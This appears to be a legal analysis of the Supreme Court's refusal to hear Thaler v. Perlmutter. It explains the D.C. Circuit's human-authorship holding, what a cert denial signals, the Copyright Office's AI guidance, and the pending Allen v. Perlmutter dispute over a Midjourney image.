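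The denial in *Thaler* suggests less about the justices' views than the 2014 orders did. The justices had never put the D.C. Circuit's ruling on hold, and the denial changed nothing for Thaler, whose picture stayed unregistered. In 2014, a later ruling for the states would have cast doubt on thousands of new marriages, so justices who expected to rule that way had a strong reason to act at once. In *Thaler*, justices who doubted the D.C. Circuit's ruling could wait without causing similar disruption.

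### When justices explain themselves

Justices sometimes explain their views in a note or opinion attached to a denial. On May 26, 2026, the Court declined to hear *Reinink v. Hart*, a dispute over police force, after considering it at eight conferences. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Unusual Denial in Reinink v. Hart* (2026) quotes the order, in which Justices Thomas and Alito noted that they would have reversed the lower court's ruling without full briefing, for essentially the reasons one appeals judge had given. Their note is good evidence of what they thought of that ruling, but it doesn't explain the other seven votes.

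In *Snope v. Brown* (2025), the Court left in place a decision upholding Maryland's ban on AR-15 rifles, although three justices would have heard the case. Justice Brett Kavanaugh voted to deny but wrote that a denial "does not mean that the Court agrees with a lower-court decision". Dorf on Law's *SCOTUS Cert Denial in AR-15 Case Underscores Perversity of Second Amendment Doctrine* (2025) points out that Kavanaugh had argued against a similar ban in a dissent as an appeals judge, and that he cited the dissent in his statement. Four justices, enough to grant the petition, therefore seem to have doubted the ruling.

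Opinions that justices write when the Court denies certiorari can mislead lower courts as well as reporters. McDonald (2021) found in *SCOTUS's Shadiest Shadow Docket* that judges cite these opinions surprisingly often as persuasive or even controlling authority, although most of the justices may hold the opposite view. No justice wrote one in *Thaler*. According to SCOTUSblog's *What you can learn from opinions regarding the denial of certiorari*, justices who vote to hear a case almost never say so publicly.

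Two older cases show how poorly an unexplained denial can predict a ruling. In 1951, the Court declined to review a case about a plane crash in Utah, in which a lower court had applied an Illinois law barring suits in the state over certain deaths elsewhere. On the last day of the same term, the justices struck down the equivalent Wisconsin rule by 5–4 in *Hughes v. Fetter*. Harper and Etherington (1951), in *What the Supreme Court Did Not Do During the 1950 Term*, suggested that the denial was procedural, because the petitioner in the Illinois case had tried to skip the court of appeals while *Hughes* was already before the justices. Anyone who read the denial as approval of the Illinois decision would have expected the wrong result in *Hughes*.

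### What a requested response signals

The Court's request for a response from the government is the best evidence that any justice was interested in *Thaler*. By custom, the justices do not grant a petition until the other side has had a chance to respond, so if the respondent has waived its response, a justice who might want to hear the case has to request one. Bloomberg Law's *Solicitor General Seeks Staff as Justices Request More Responses* (2023) reported that the Court had been asking the government for more responses in criminal cases. If the same is true of civil cases, a request is slightly weaker evidence of interest than it used to be.

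Thaler's earlier petition, in *Thaler v. Vidal*, is a useful comparison. It challenged the Federal Circuit's holding that only a human can be named as the inventor on a US patent. The Supreme Court docket, *Stephen Thaler, Petitioner v. Katherine K. Vidal* (2023), shows that the government waived its right to respond and the justices never requested a response. Three friend-of-the-court briefs arrived in April 2023, one from a group that included Lessig and Yanisky-Ravid. The Court denied the petition on April 24, three days after the first conference scheduled to consider it.

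At least one justice therefore showed interest in the copyright case, whereas the patent docket contains no sign of such interest. But the request does not show which side that justice favored, and the justice may have lost interest after the government pointed out the problems with Thaler's record in its answer.

Yablon notes in *Justice Sotomayor and the Certiorari Process* that when the Court holds a petition over, a justice may want more time to think or to win over colleagues. Once the justices had the government's brief and Thaler's reply, they disposed of his copyright petition after a single conference, without holding it over.

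A law firm's article on JD Supra concluded that the *Vidal* denial essentially foreclosed further court review of AI inventorship. That is a reasonable forecast for patents, because other courts of appeals have little opportunity to disagree with the Federal Circuit. But copyright appeals go to the regional circuits, and if one of them disagrees with the D.C. Circuit, the justices will face a conflict between circuits, which they did not in *Thaler*.

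### How far to change an estimate

A simple calculation shows how little a typical denial reveals. The grant rates are illustrative, because nobody can observe how the Court would have ruled in the cases it refused.

Suppose someone thought on March 1 that the Court, if it heard Thaler's case, was equally likely to affirm or reverse. Suppose also that the justices grant 1% of petitions when they would affirm and 5% when they would reverse, since they have more reason to take a case they think was wrongly decided. Out of 100 petitions of each kind, they would deny 99 of the first and 95 of the second. The Court would have affirmed in 99 of those 194 denied cases, so the denial raises the estimated chance that it would affirm in Thaler's case from 50% to about 51%.

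If the grant rates were 3% and 20%, the Court would deny 97 and 80 petitions, and the estimate would rise to about 55%. In general, if *p* is the initial probability that the Court would affirm, *a* is the grant rate when it would affirm and *r* is the rate when it would reverse, the probability after a denial is:

*p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)]

The Court's actual grant rates are closer to the first example. If the starting odds are even, the Court would grant 3% of petitions overall under the first pair of rates and 11.5% under the second. Feldman (2025) puts the recent rate at around 1% for all petitions and 3–5% for paid ones. Paid petitions are those filed with the $300 fee, as SCOTUSblog explains, and usually come from people with lawyers. Thaler's petition was paid.

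The Court's low rate of granting review also limits how much a denial can reveal, because most petitions are denied whether or not the Court agrees with the ruling below. If the Court grants 5% of petitions, and we start by assuming a 50% chance that it agrees with the ruling, a denial can raise that chance to at most about 53%, even if the justices never take a case in which they would affirm.

A denial is stronger evidence of the justices' views when there was good reason to expect a grant. Thaler's chances of a grant were probably better than average after the Court requested a response. If they were 20%, the upper limit would be 62.5%. The 2014 marriage cases may have been a more extreme example. If the justices had been 90% likely to step in when they disagreed with the lower courts and 10% likely when they agreed, the denials would have raised the probability that they agreed from 50%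 to 90%.

Even odds may also be the wrong starting point for *Thaler*. Someone who finds the D.C. Circuit's reading of the Copyright Act convincing might have seen an 80% chance that the justices would affirm before the denial. With grant rates of 1% and 5%, the denial raises that to about 81%, so nearly all of that person's confidence comes from the reading of the statute.

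## What the D.C. Circuit held and what it left open

The Supreme Court gave no reasons, so the last court to explain the law on AI authorship in the case was the D.C. Circuit, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, 130 F.4th 1039 (D.C. Cir. 2025). Judge Millett wrote the 24-page opinion, joined by Judges Robert Wilkins and Judith Rogers, neither of whom wrote separately.

The court held that the Copyright Act of 1976 requires a work to be "authored in the first instance by a human being". Thaler's form named a machine, the Creativity Machine, as the only author, so the court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register the work. Millett used the word "holding" for this rule. Because of the words "in the first instance", a company can still own a copyright from the moment an employee creates a work, as long as the employee is human.

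The opinion dates Thaler's application to May 19, 2019, while Abbott's petition dates it to November 3, 2018. The ruling does not depend on the date.

### How Judge Howell had reasoned

The district court reached the same result through different reasoning. The often-quoted phrase "bedrock requirement" is Howell's, and it appears in the appeals court's opinion only where Millett summarizes Howell's ruling.

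Howell concluded from dictionary definitions of "author" that a copyrightable work needs an originator capable of intellectual, creative or artistic labor. She then argued from history that the originator must be human. The founders wanted copyright to encourage people to create, and machines need no encouragement. The Copyright Act of 1909 allowed a "person" to secure copyright for "his work", and according to a House report, the 1976 Act kept the old standard of authorship "without change". The word "person" is weaker evidence than she suggested, since in statutes it often includes companies.

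Howell relied mainly on *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), in which the Supreme Court upheld copyright in a photograph. A camera only reproduces what is in front of it, but the photographer had imagined the picture, posed the sitter, chosen the costume and arranged the light. Howell took this to mean that copyright can cover creative work made with new tools, as long as a person has creative control.

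She also collected cases about more unusual authors. In one, a woman had filled nearly thirty notebooks with what she believed a "Voice" was dictating to her. In another, the claimant had taken down letters attributed to a spirit named Phylos the Thibetan. In such disputes, courts protected what people had added by selecting, arranging or editing the messages. The Seventh Circuit refused copyright in a living garden because its form came from nature. When a macaque photographed itself, the Ninth Circuit decided only that the animal could not sue under the Copyright Act.

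Howell spelled out a consequence that Millett left implicit. If the Office correctly refuses to register a work because it is not the kind of thing copyright covers, the work never had a copyright. On her reasoning, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" was free of copyright from the day the machine produced it, so there was no copyright for Thaler to own.

### The statutory argument

The Copyright Act does not define "author". Millett worked out the meaning from its provisions on authors and on machines.

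| Subject and section of the Act | Rule | Millett's point about machines |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership, 201(a) | The copyright belongs to the author as soon as the work exists | A machine cannot own property |
| Duration, 302(a) | Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years | A machine has no "life", and people do not generally measure its working span in those terms |
| Inheritance, 203(a)(2) | When an author dies, the right to cancel an earlier transfer passes to a spouse, children or grandchildren | A machine has no spouse or heirs |
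| Signature, 204(a) | An owner who transfers a copyright must sign a document | A machine has no signature and no legal capacity to give one |
| Nationality, 104(a) | The Act protects unpublished works whatever the author's nationality or domicile | A machine has neither |
| Intent, 101 | Authors of a joint work must intend to merge their contributions | A machine has no mind and intends nothing |
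| Machines, 101 and 117 | Machines are devices that people use, own and repair | A machine is an author's tool |

She then substituted "machine" for "author" throughout the Act, which would make the statute refer to a machine's widow, children and domicile.

No single row of the table is a test of authorship, as Millett made clear. Many authors have no children or conventional signature. In the nineteenth century, copyright protected books by married women even though the law barred the women from owning the copyrights. Millett cited a Mrs. Terhune, whose authorship the Supreme Court recognized in 1892. This example is hard to reconcile with Millett's statement three pages earlier that an entity unable to own property cannot be an author under the statute. Her answer was that the current Act, "taken as a whole", is best read as requiring a human. A news report that gives one row as the reason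 Thaler lost ("AI can't own property, court says") therefore misdescribes her argument.

Abbott replied that the listed provisions prove little. Congress wrote rules about lifespans and heirs because most authors have been people, Abbott argued, and those rules do not show what should happen when a work has no such author. The petition added that section 102(b) excludes ideas, procedures, systems and several other things from copyright, but does not mention works by machines. These are fair points against relying on any one provision, but they are weaker against the provisions taken together, because Thaler still needed to point to some part of the Act that treats a nonhuman creator as an author.

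Millett's second argument was that "author" already had a settled meaning when Congress passed the Act. In 1966, the Register of Copyrights told Congress that the crucial question about computer-made works seemed to be whether they were "basically" of human authorship. The Office's 1973 manual required a work to owe its origin to "a human agent". In 1974, Congress created a commission on new technology, CONTU. Nobody at its meetings before the Act passed suggested that a computer could be an author. CONTU's final report compared the computer to a camera or a typewriter and called it "an inert instrument". Millett inferred that Congress had adopted this understanding of authors as human.

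The historical evidence is weaker than Millett's conclusion. The Register only raised a question in 1966, and CONTU's report came out in 1978, two years after the Act. The commission also believed that a computer does only what someone directs it to do, in the way they direct, which describes 1970s software better than an image generator. Still, all of these sources support her conclusion, and she cited none from the period that contradicts it.

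Abbott objected to the inference itself. He quoted the Supreme Court's remark in *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989) that Congress's silence is "just that—silence", and he cited *Loper Bright* (2024), which requires courts to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to agencies. Millett had also cited *Loper Bright*. She treated the Copyright Office's old practice as evidence of what Congress meant in 1976, and did not defer to the Office's present view. Whether her approach differs in substance from deference is one of the better questions the Supreme Court could have taken up.

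### Companies as authors

Thaler's strongest textual argument was that the Copyright Act already allows nonhuman authors. Under section 201(b), the employer "is considered the author" of a work that an employee creates on the job. Companies and governments have been authors on this basis for decades.

Millett treated the word "considered" as decisive. On her reading, a human creates the work, and the law instantly transfers authorship and the rights to whoever hired that person. If Congress had thought of employers as authors in the ordinary sense, she wrote, it would have said that they "are" the author. She added that Congress was careful not to use "author" by itself for nonhuman entities.

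Abbott challenged that last claim with two definitions in section 101 that Millett's opinion does not discuss. The definition of a "United States work" refers to works whose authors are "legal entities" with headquarters in the United States, without using the word "considered". The other defines an "anonymous work" as a work for which "no natural person is identified as author". Abbott argued that if Congress had meant only people who hide their names, it could have said so.

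The first definition does count against Millett's remark about careful drafting. But Abbott's quotation leaves out that the phrase "legal entities" applies only to audiovisual works, such as films, which studios commonly make through employees. Section 201(b) makes the employer the author "for purposes of this title", so one would expect other provisions in the title to treat companies as authors. The second quotation is also incomplete. The full definition covers works "on the copies or phonorecords of which" no natural person is identified, so it depends on what is printed on the copy, and a novel with no name on its cover was still written by a person. Both definitions show that an author under the statute may be a company or may be unnamed, but not that a work can begin without a person.

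Thaler also argued that the Creativity Machine was his employee, which would make him, as its employer, the author. Abbott cited *Horror Inc. v. Miller* (2021), in which the Second Circuit held that "employee" can mean something different in copyright law than in labor law. Millett answered that the Act protects only "original works of authorship", including works made for hire, so a human must have created the work before an employer can claim it. Howell had also noted that the definition of a work made for hire refers to "his or her employment" or to an agreement that both parties sign.

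Thaler's remaining theory relied on property law, under which the owner of a cow owns her calf. Abbott wrote that the rule goes back at least to Roman times, and that a sixth-century Irish king applied it to books, declaring that a copy belongs to its book as a calf belongs to its cow. Howell replied that no rule of ownership could help Thaler when there was no copyright to own. Sauer and colleagues pointed to section 202, which separates a copyright from the physical object. If Thaler's machine painted a canvas, he might well own the canvas, but that would not give him the right to stop others from copying the picture.

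### Accidents, cameras and incentives

In the petition, Abbott also accused the Copyright Office of policing how people make art. He relied on *Star Athletica v. Varsity Brands* (2017), where the Supreme Court treated how and why a designer had created a decorative feature as irrelevant. The government answered that *Star Athletica* was about which parts of a useful object can be copyrighted, not who counts as an author.

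Abbott also gave examples of copyright in works that involved luck. Photographers get copyright for being in the right place at the right time, and in 1951 the Second Circuit remarked that a copyist startled by a clap of thunder might produce a variation by accident, adopt it as his own and copyright it. The government replied that nobody in the photography cases had named the camera as the author. The thunder example might help a person who selected a machine's output and claimed it as his own work, but Thaler had named the machine as the author on the form.

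Millett gave little weight to the warning that her rule would discourage creativity. She wrote that machines do not respond to economic incentives and that people can still seek copyright in what they make with AI. She allowed that someone might one day build a machine that does respond to incentives, and mentioned Data, the android in *Star Trek*, but she left the question of how the law should treat such a machine to Congress and the Copyright Office.

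### Three questions the court did not decide

Millett decided the case under the Copyright Act and did not rule on the Copyright Office's argument that the Constitution, which lets Congress grant rights to "Authors", itself requires a human author. Her ruling therefore does not stop Congress from amending the Act to protect machine-made works. Phyllis Schlafly Eagles later urged the justices to consider the constitutional question.

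Millett also did not decide whether Thaler was the author because he had built and used the machine. His opening brief spent about ten pages on that argument, but Howell had already found that he gave it up before the Copyright Office. The brief disputed that finding in a single sentence, which called it a "misunderstanding of the record below". Millett found this too bare to preserve the issue for appeal. Thaler had therefore waived the argument, meaning that he lost it by failing to raise it properly, whatever its merits. It is accurate to report that he lost the chance to argue that he was the author, but not that the court found he was not.

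The third open question, and the one that matters most to artists, is how much a person must contribute to an AI-assisted work. Millett noted that the Office had registered some works by people who used AI and refused others, including the images in *Zarya of the Dawn*. She cited the Motion Picture Association's concern that a broad definition of generative AI could cover tools that filmmakers already use. She set these disagreements aside as "neither here nor there" because Thaler had listed a machine as the sole author. Howell had also expected "challenging questions" about how much human input is enough, and had not tried to answer them. A year after Millett's opinion, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) advised clients that neither the courts nor the Copyright Office had drawn a bright line.

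### The dispute over "traditional" authorship

Thaler disputes that he claimed no part in making the picture. In his reply to the government, Abbott wrote that Thaler had disclaimed only "traditional human authorship". The stronger statement that the work had no "creative contribution from a human actor" came from the Copyright Office's Review Board, and the D.C. Circuit and then the government quoted it.

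Abbott is right that the phrase came from the Board, so it should not be attributed to Thaler. Thaler told the Office that the work "lacks traditional human authorship", and the petition says he also identified himself as the machine's user and programmer.

The rest of the record is less helpful to Thaler. The sentence about traditional authorship continues "it was autonomously generated by an AI", which matches what he had put on the application form. According to the petition, he brought up his roles as user and programmer when explaining who should own the copyright, which is a separate matter from who made the picture. Howell noted that Thaler never tried to correct the Office's understanding while it was considering his case. He did not say that he had "provided instructions and directed his AI" until he was in court, and a court reviewing an agency's decision normally considers only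 the facts the agency had.

Still, Thaler's objection gives reporters a reason to write that the courts *treated* the picture as having no human author, since no court heard evidence about what he did.

### Three sentences checked against the opinion

The statement "AI cannot be an author" is close to the D.C. Circuit's holding, but the opinion supports it only as a statement about the Copyright Act. Without that limit, readers could take it as a claim about the Constitution or about whether machines are creative, and the court decided neither question. An accurate version is "The D.C. Circuit held that a machine cannot be an author under the Copyright Act."

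The opinion contradicts the claim that **"AI art cannot be copyrighted."** Millett wrote that the human-authorship requirement does not prohibit copyright in work "made by or with the assistance of artificial intelligence", as long as the author is a person. She explained that the author may be the person who "created, operated, or used" the AI. She left open how much that person must do, so the passage does not guarantee copyright to every user. The claim would be accurate if limited to fully AI-generated art, for which nobody claims a human author. The mistake is older than the appeal. The day after Howell's decision, Mitchell (2023) predicted in *Exactly the Wrong AI Copyrightability Case* that people would share links headed "Court Rules AI Art Can't Be Copyrighted", and wrote that they would be wrong.

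The opinion neither supports nor contradicts the claim that **"prompts are never enough"** to make someone an author. Thaler had not claimed authorship through prompts when he applied, and Millett did not rule on that question. The claim resembles a conclusion in the Copyright Office's January 2025 report, but the Office limited its conclusion to "current generally available technology", so "never" overstates the Office's view.

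## Who is bound after the denial

The D.C. Circuit's ruling binds the same courts after the denial as it did before. Later panels of that court and the federal trial judges in Washington must follow its holding that a copyrightable work needs a human author. Judges elsewhere may follow it but don't have to. The law firm Knobbe Martens was therefore wrong to tell readers that the denial "essentially applies this principle nationwide." Its claim that any change will probably now have to come from Congress is doubtful, because another court of appeals could read the Copyright Act differently and the Supreme Court could then settle the disagreement.

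In *Can AI Author Copyrightable Work?*, Greenberg and Ganir (2026) correctly wrote that the Court "left intact" the D.C. Circuit's decision. But they said the decision covered art "without meaningful human contribution", a threshold the D.C. Circuit never set.

| Who | Effect of the D.C. Circuit's decision | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Stephen Thaler | Ends his challenge to the refusal | Nothing in that lawsuit |
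| Later D.C. Circuit panels | They must follow the holding | The full D.C. Circuit, the Supreme Court or Congress |
| District judges in Washington, D.C. | They must follow the holding | The same three |
| Other courts of appeals, and the district judges under them | They may follow the reasoning | Their own precedents, the Supreme Court or Congress |
| The Copyright Office | Upholds its refusal and leaves the rest of its policy alone | New guidance from the Office, within the statute |
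| The Supreme Court | None | Not applicable |
| Congress | None; it can amend the Act | The Constitution, if it requires a human author |

### Thaler, Washington and Congress

Thaler cannot sue the Copyright Office again over this application, even if a later court takes a different view of the law, because a final judgment bars the losing side from suing the same opponent again over the same claim. He could perhaps file a new application naming himself as the author, since the D.C. Circuit never decided whether he was. But he would have to explain why he first told the Office that the machine had worked autonomously. He has also told lawyers at Mayer Brown that he neither prompted the system nor altered the picture afterwards, which would make it even harder to claim authorship.

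The judgment has no force in other countries. According to the Artificial Inventor Project, the website of Thaler's legal team, an application to register a copyright is pending in India.

A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit must follow an earlier panel's holding, but not everything in Judge Millett's opinion is part of the holding. Her statement that people can still have copyright in work they make with AI is often quoted to reassure artists, but she did not need it to reject an application that named a machine as the author. A later panel could arguably treat it as non-binding guidance. Judge Howell's opinion has less force, because a district judge's decision does not bind other district judges, even on the same court.

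The D.C. Circuit hears a disproportionate number of registration disputes because the Copyright Office is in Washington, and anyone the Office turns down can sue there. But the federal law on where to sue an agency, 28 U.S.C. § 1391(e), generally also lets people sue in the district where they live. An applicant who dislikes the D.C. Circuit's rule can therefore usually avoid it by filing in their home district.

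The justices can reject the D.C. Circuit's reading in any later case. Congress could also change the statute, using as a model a 1988 British law that treats the person who made the arrangements necessary for a computer-generated work's creation as its author. If Congress copied that rule, opponents could still argue that the Constitution requires a human creator, a question the D.C. Circuit left undecided.

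### What other courts already had

Judges outside Washington can draw on some older decisions. The US Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (January 2026), a brief in a Colorado case about AI art, lists the main ones and states that courts had "uniformly" limited copyright to human creations. That fairly describes the results, but the cases are few and most decided something narrower.

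*Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), the photography case that Howell relied on, is the closest Supreme Court precedent, and every American court must follow it. A lithographic company had copied Napoleon Sarony's portrait of Oscar Wilde and argued that Congress had no power to give copyright to photographs. The Court held that Congress had that power, so far as photographs represent the "original intellectual conceptions of the author". It defined an author as the person "to whom anything owes its origin", and found that Sarony's choices in composing the portrait made him one.

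The justices assumed that an author would be a person, but nobody in the case had claimed otherwise. They also declined to decide whether an ordinary photograph, taken without such choices, could be copyrighted. They therefore gave judges a way to think about people who use machines, but did not directly address pictures a machine makes alone. Both sides in the Colorado case rely on the decision.

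*Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), a case about a living garden, comes closest to a general rule. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, stated flatly that authors must be human. A judge in Chicago would have to take that statement seriously. A litigant with an AI-generated picture could still try to distinguish the case, since it concerned plants and the court had a second reason for its result, that a garden changes too much to count as a fixed work.

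In *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra* (1997), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, upheld the copyright in a book credited to celestial beings. The court found the necessary human creativity in the work of the book's compilers, who had chosen and worded the questions they put to the supposed celestial authors. Those questions had shaped the order and structure of the answers. This is probably the closest older case to prompting. But the protection rested on selection and arrangement, so the case does not establish that someone who asks a question owns the wording of the reply.

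*Naruto v. Slater* (2018), the monkey selfie case, is the narrowest of the four. The Ninth Circuit ruled only on whether the animal could sue, and did not decide whether the photographer who owned the camera had a copyright in the picture. The plaintiff in a typical AI dispute is human, so a rule about who may sue settles very little.

### The Copyright Office's policy

The Copyright Office decides what to register, and most artists will encounter its policy long before they go before a judge. The policy is spread over several documents, the oldest of which is the *Compendium of U.S. Copyright Office Practices*, an examiners' manual that the Office revises from time to time. Bomboy notes that the manual cites two cases for the human-author rule, *Burrow-Giles* and the *Trade-Mark Cases* (1879). In the latter, the Supreme Court held that trademarks were not the kind of creative work that the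 Constitution's copyright clause covers.

The Office's March 2023 guidance on AI requires applicants to disclose AI-generated material if there is more than a trivial amount of it, and to exclude it from the claim with a short statement. The Office compares prompts to instructions given to a commissioned artist. If someone asks for a poem about copyright law in Shakespeare's style, the software chooses the rhymes, the words in each line and the structure. In the Office's view, the user has therefore supplied an idea, which copyright does not protect, and the software has supplied the expression.

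The Office then asked for public comments and received more than 10,000, about half of them on whether AI output can have copyright. Its conclusions are in the US Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), which it published that January:

- Using AI to assist human creativity does not affect copyright in the result.
- Material that AI generates entirely, or without enough human control over the expression, has no copyright.
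- Given how current, generally available technology works, prompts alone do not provide enough control.
- Examiners must judge human contributions case by case, and Congress does not need to change the law.

In the Colorado brief a year later, the US Copyright Office said it had registered "thousands" of works created using AI, but the only source it cited was the 2025 report, which counted hundreds. These registrations generally cover what a person contributed. For *Zarya of the Dawn*, for example, the Office excluded the images but registered the text and the arrangement of words and pictures. It would therefore be wrong for a headline to say either that the Office has "copyrighted thousands of AI images" or that it bans them.

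#### How much courts must defer

None of these documents has the force of a statute. Until 2024, under the *Chevron* doctrine, federal courts often accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges can still find the Office's reading of "author" persuasive, especially if the Office has long held it, but they need not adopt it.

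*Loper Bright* gives applicants limited help, though. When someone challenges a refusal under the Administrative Procedure Act, the court still defers to the agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence in the record supports them. The Office also argues that *Loper Bright* does not affect how an agency applies a settled legal standard to a particular record.

In a dispute about prompting, the judge owes the Copyright Office no deference on what "author" means, which is a question of law, but usually owes it deference on factual questions such as how closely a particular image generator follows its instructions. Much may depend on whether the judge treats the statement that prompts do not give a user enough control as one of law or of fact.

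### How the question can reach other courts

Under section 408(a) of the Copyright Act, copyright does not depend on registration, so the Copyright Office's refusal to register a work does not itself end any copyright in it. A registration certificate helps mainly in court, where it creates a presumption that the copyright is valid.

If the Office refuses to register a work, the applicant can still sue for infringement under section 411(a) after notifying the Register, who may join the case to argue about registrability. The court then decides for itself whether the work has copyright. In *Paul Morelli Design v. Tiffany* (2002), a jewelry dispute, a federal judge in Pennsylvania wrote that the Office's refusal deserved some deference but did not bind the jury.

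Section 411(a) allows this route only if the applicant submitted the application "in proper form", and the Office takes the position that an application is not in proper form if it fails to exclude AI-generated material. Someone who refuses on principle to disclaim anything may therefore face an argument that the suit cannot go ahead. A court would have to decide whether the Office can block a suit in this way when the need for a disclaimer depends on the question in dispute.

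Copyright owners can sue for infringement wherever the defendant does business, so the issue could come up in any circuit. It can also come up when the owner has already registered the work, if the defendant argues that a machine made the copied part.

### Allen v. Perlmutter

The case most likely to produce the next ruling is in Denver. Jason Allen, an artist, used the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture of women in Victorian dress on a stage. It won first place in the digital art competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. He applied to register the copyright on September 21, 2022, naming himself as the sole author and not mentioning AI. The examiner knew from press coverage that he had used Midjourney and asked how he had made the picture.

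In *Plaintiff's Complaint and Request for Declaratory Relief and Demand for Jury Trial*, Allen (2024) says he entered a prompt, got four images, worked out which instructions had taken effect, and rewrote the prompt, repeating this process at least 624 times. He estimates that this took 114.4 hours, allowing about one minute to generate each set of images and ten to review it. He then improved the resolution with Gigapixel AI and edited the picture in Photoshop. He compares himself to a film director who keeps asking a cameraman for another take.

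The Office refused registration in December 2022 and twice more in 2023. It was willing to consider registering Allen's own edits if he disclaimed the Midjourney image underneath, but he wanted copyright in the whole picture. He sued on September 26, 2024. According to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* page, the judge is William J. Martinez, and in April 2025 Allen hired the lawyer who was also representing Thaler.

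Thaler needed a court to accept a work without a human author. Allen says that he is the author of his work, so he can win even if the court agrees with the D.C. Circuit that a human author is required. *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* (2025) quotes a brief supporting Allen, in which the law professor Edward Lee pointed out that the court hearing Allen's case is the first federal court to review the Office's test of authorship for a work made by prompting.

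#### Allen's arguments and the Office's answers

Allen asked for judgment without a trial in August 2025. IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) summarizes the motion, which starts from the Supreme Court's statement in *Feist* that copyright requires only a very low level of creativity. Allen argued that nobody could call the picture ordinary, since it had won an art competition. The Office replied that it objected because the creative choices visible in the image were not his, and that it had never found the picture unoriginal. This answer seems right on that point, because a picture's originality may not come from the person who claims it.

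The harder disagreement is over whether 624 prompts amount to creative control. Allen says that he chose the subject, style, colors and era, and kept going until the picture matched what he had imagined. The US Copyright Office answers that these are ideas, and that effort does not turn ideas into expression. It cites *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), in which the Ninth Circuit held that a woman who told programmers what their software should do was not an author of the code. By contrast, it also cites *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), in which a man who had directed a printer in detail could be the author of a map because the printer had only carried out his instructions. Allen's argument therefore depends on Midjourney being more like the printer than the programmers.

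The Office cites Midjourney's own documentation, in which the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve pitchers that differed in shape, shade and eye color. Midjourney also warned users who asked for a party with "no cake" to expect a cake. The Office adds that nothing in the record suggests Allen's first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney handled the last one. Each time, he could only take the whole image or try again.

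Most of the Office's examples involve short prompts, however, and Allen's may have been far more detailed. The other side can't tell, because he described only the types of instruction he had used and declined to give the Office his wording, comparing disclosure to explaining a magic trick. Since the court will normally see only the agency's record, his refusal probably hurts him more than it hurts the Office.

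Like Thaler, Allen points to photographs that depend on luck, and he adds that courts have never asked whether photographers controlled every detail. The Office accepts that chance does not rule out copyright, but it thinks the randomness shows how much of the picture came from the software. It cites *Harney v. Sony Pictures* (2013), in which the First Circuit held that a photographer's copyright did not cover his subjects' pose or clothes, or the church behind them. *Harney* helps the Office but does not fully answer the comparison, because the photographer still had a copyright in his picture. Allen could argue that he should have at least a limited one in the Midjourney image.

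Allen and the Office also disagree about the phrase "traditional elements of authorship", which the Office took from a Register's annual report in the 1960s. Allen says this test is invented, and that the Office uses it to police artists' methods and narrow the constitutional meaning of "author". The Office says it is only restating *Burrow-Giles* and later cases in plainer words. It adds that the Constitution lets Congress create copyrights but doesn't give applicants a right to registration.

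The Office's argument about method is weaker. To show that Allen's hours of work are irrelevant, it quotes *Meshwerks v. Toyota* (2008), a Tenth Circuit decision that, unlike *Thaler*, is binding in Denver. Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote in that decision that courts assessing originality look "only at the final product, not the process". Yet the Office refused Allen because of his process. It can answer that Gorsuch was discussing originality and that this dispute is about who the author was, but a judge may ask why process matters to authorship and not to originality.

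#### What a ruling would settle

Allen filed his last reply on February 27, 2026, the day the justices considered Thaler's petition. In *Generative AI, Human Inputs, and Copyright Protection*, the law firm McBrayer expected a decision in the second or third quarter of the year. Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) still described the case as undecided on July 7, and no ruling appears to have followed by early December.

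Judge Martinez could avoid the main question by upholding the refusal on the ground that Allen would not disclaim the material he did not create, if he finds that the picture contains more than a trivial amount of it. If Allen wins, the court will probably order the Office to reconsider. In his complaint, Allen asked the court to order registration, but the government says courts have no power to do that. The headline "AI artist wins copyright" would therefore be premature even if Allen won.

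Either way, a district judge's decision would not bind judges in other cases. An appeal would go to the Tenth Circuit, whose holding would bind federal courts in Colorado, Kansas, New Mexico, Oklahoma, Utah and Wyoming. A decision for Allen there would not conflict with *Thaler*, because the D.C. Circuit expressly declined to rule on AI-assisted works.

The age of the technology also limits what the case can decide. Allen used a 2022 version of Midjourney, and the Office says in a footnote that the dispute does not concern newer models, released from early 2025, that let people revise an image step by step in plain English. An artist who tells such a model to move one figure and darken the sky has a stronger claim to control than Allen had, and would not necessarily lose just because Allen did.

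Anyone who finds a later decision citing *Thaler* should check which court issued it and whether the judges needed the human-author rule to decide the case, rather than rely on lawyers' articles. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (May 2026) said that, after the Supreme Court's refusal, it "appears settled" that AI cannot be an author. That is a reasonable forecast, but only the courts in Washington, D.C., have to treat the point as settled.

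### Washington, Denver and Los Angeles

Suppose an applicant names an image generator as the only author of a picture, the Copyright Office refuses to register it, and she sues in Washington. The district judge must rule against her, even if he thinks Millett misread the Act, and so must a panel of the D.C. Circuit. Her realistic hope is review by the full court or the Supreme Court. If she had instead named herself and described her prompts, the judge would not be bound by *Thaler* and would have to decide whether she had contributed enough.

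If an artist in Denver files the first kind of application and sues there, the judge must follow the Supreme Court and the Tenth Circuit but can disagree with the D.C. Circuit. The judge would probably still rule for the government, since the older cases favor that result and Millett's reading of the statute is hard to rebut. If the judge ruled for the artist and the Tenth Circuit affirmed, two courts of appeals would disagree about whether a work needs a human author, a kind of conflict that did not exist when the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler.

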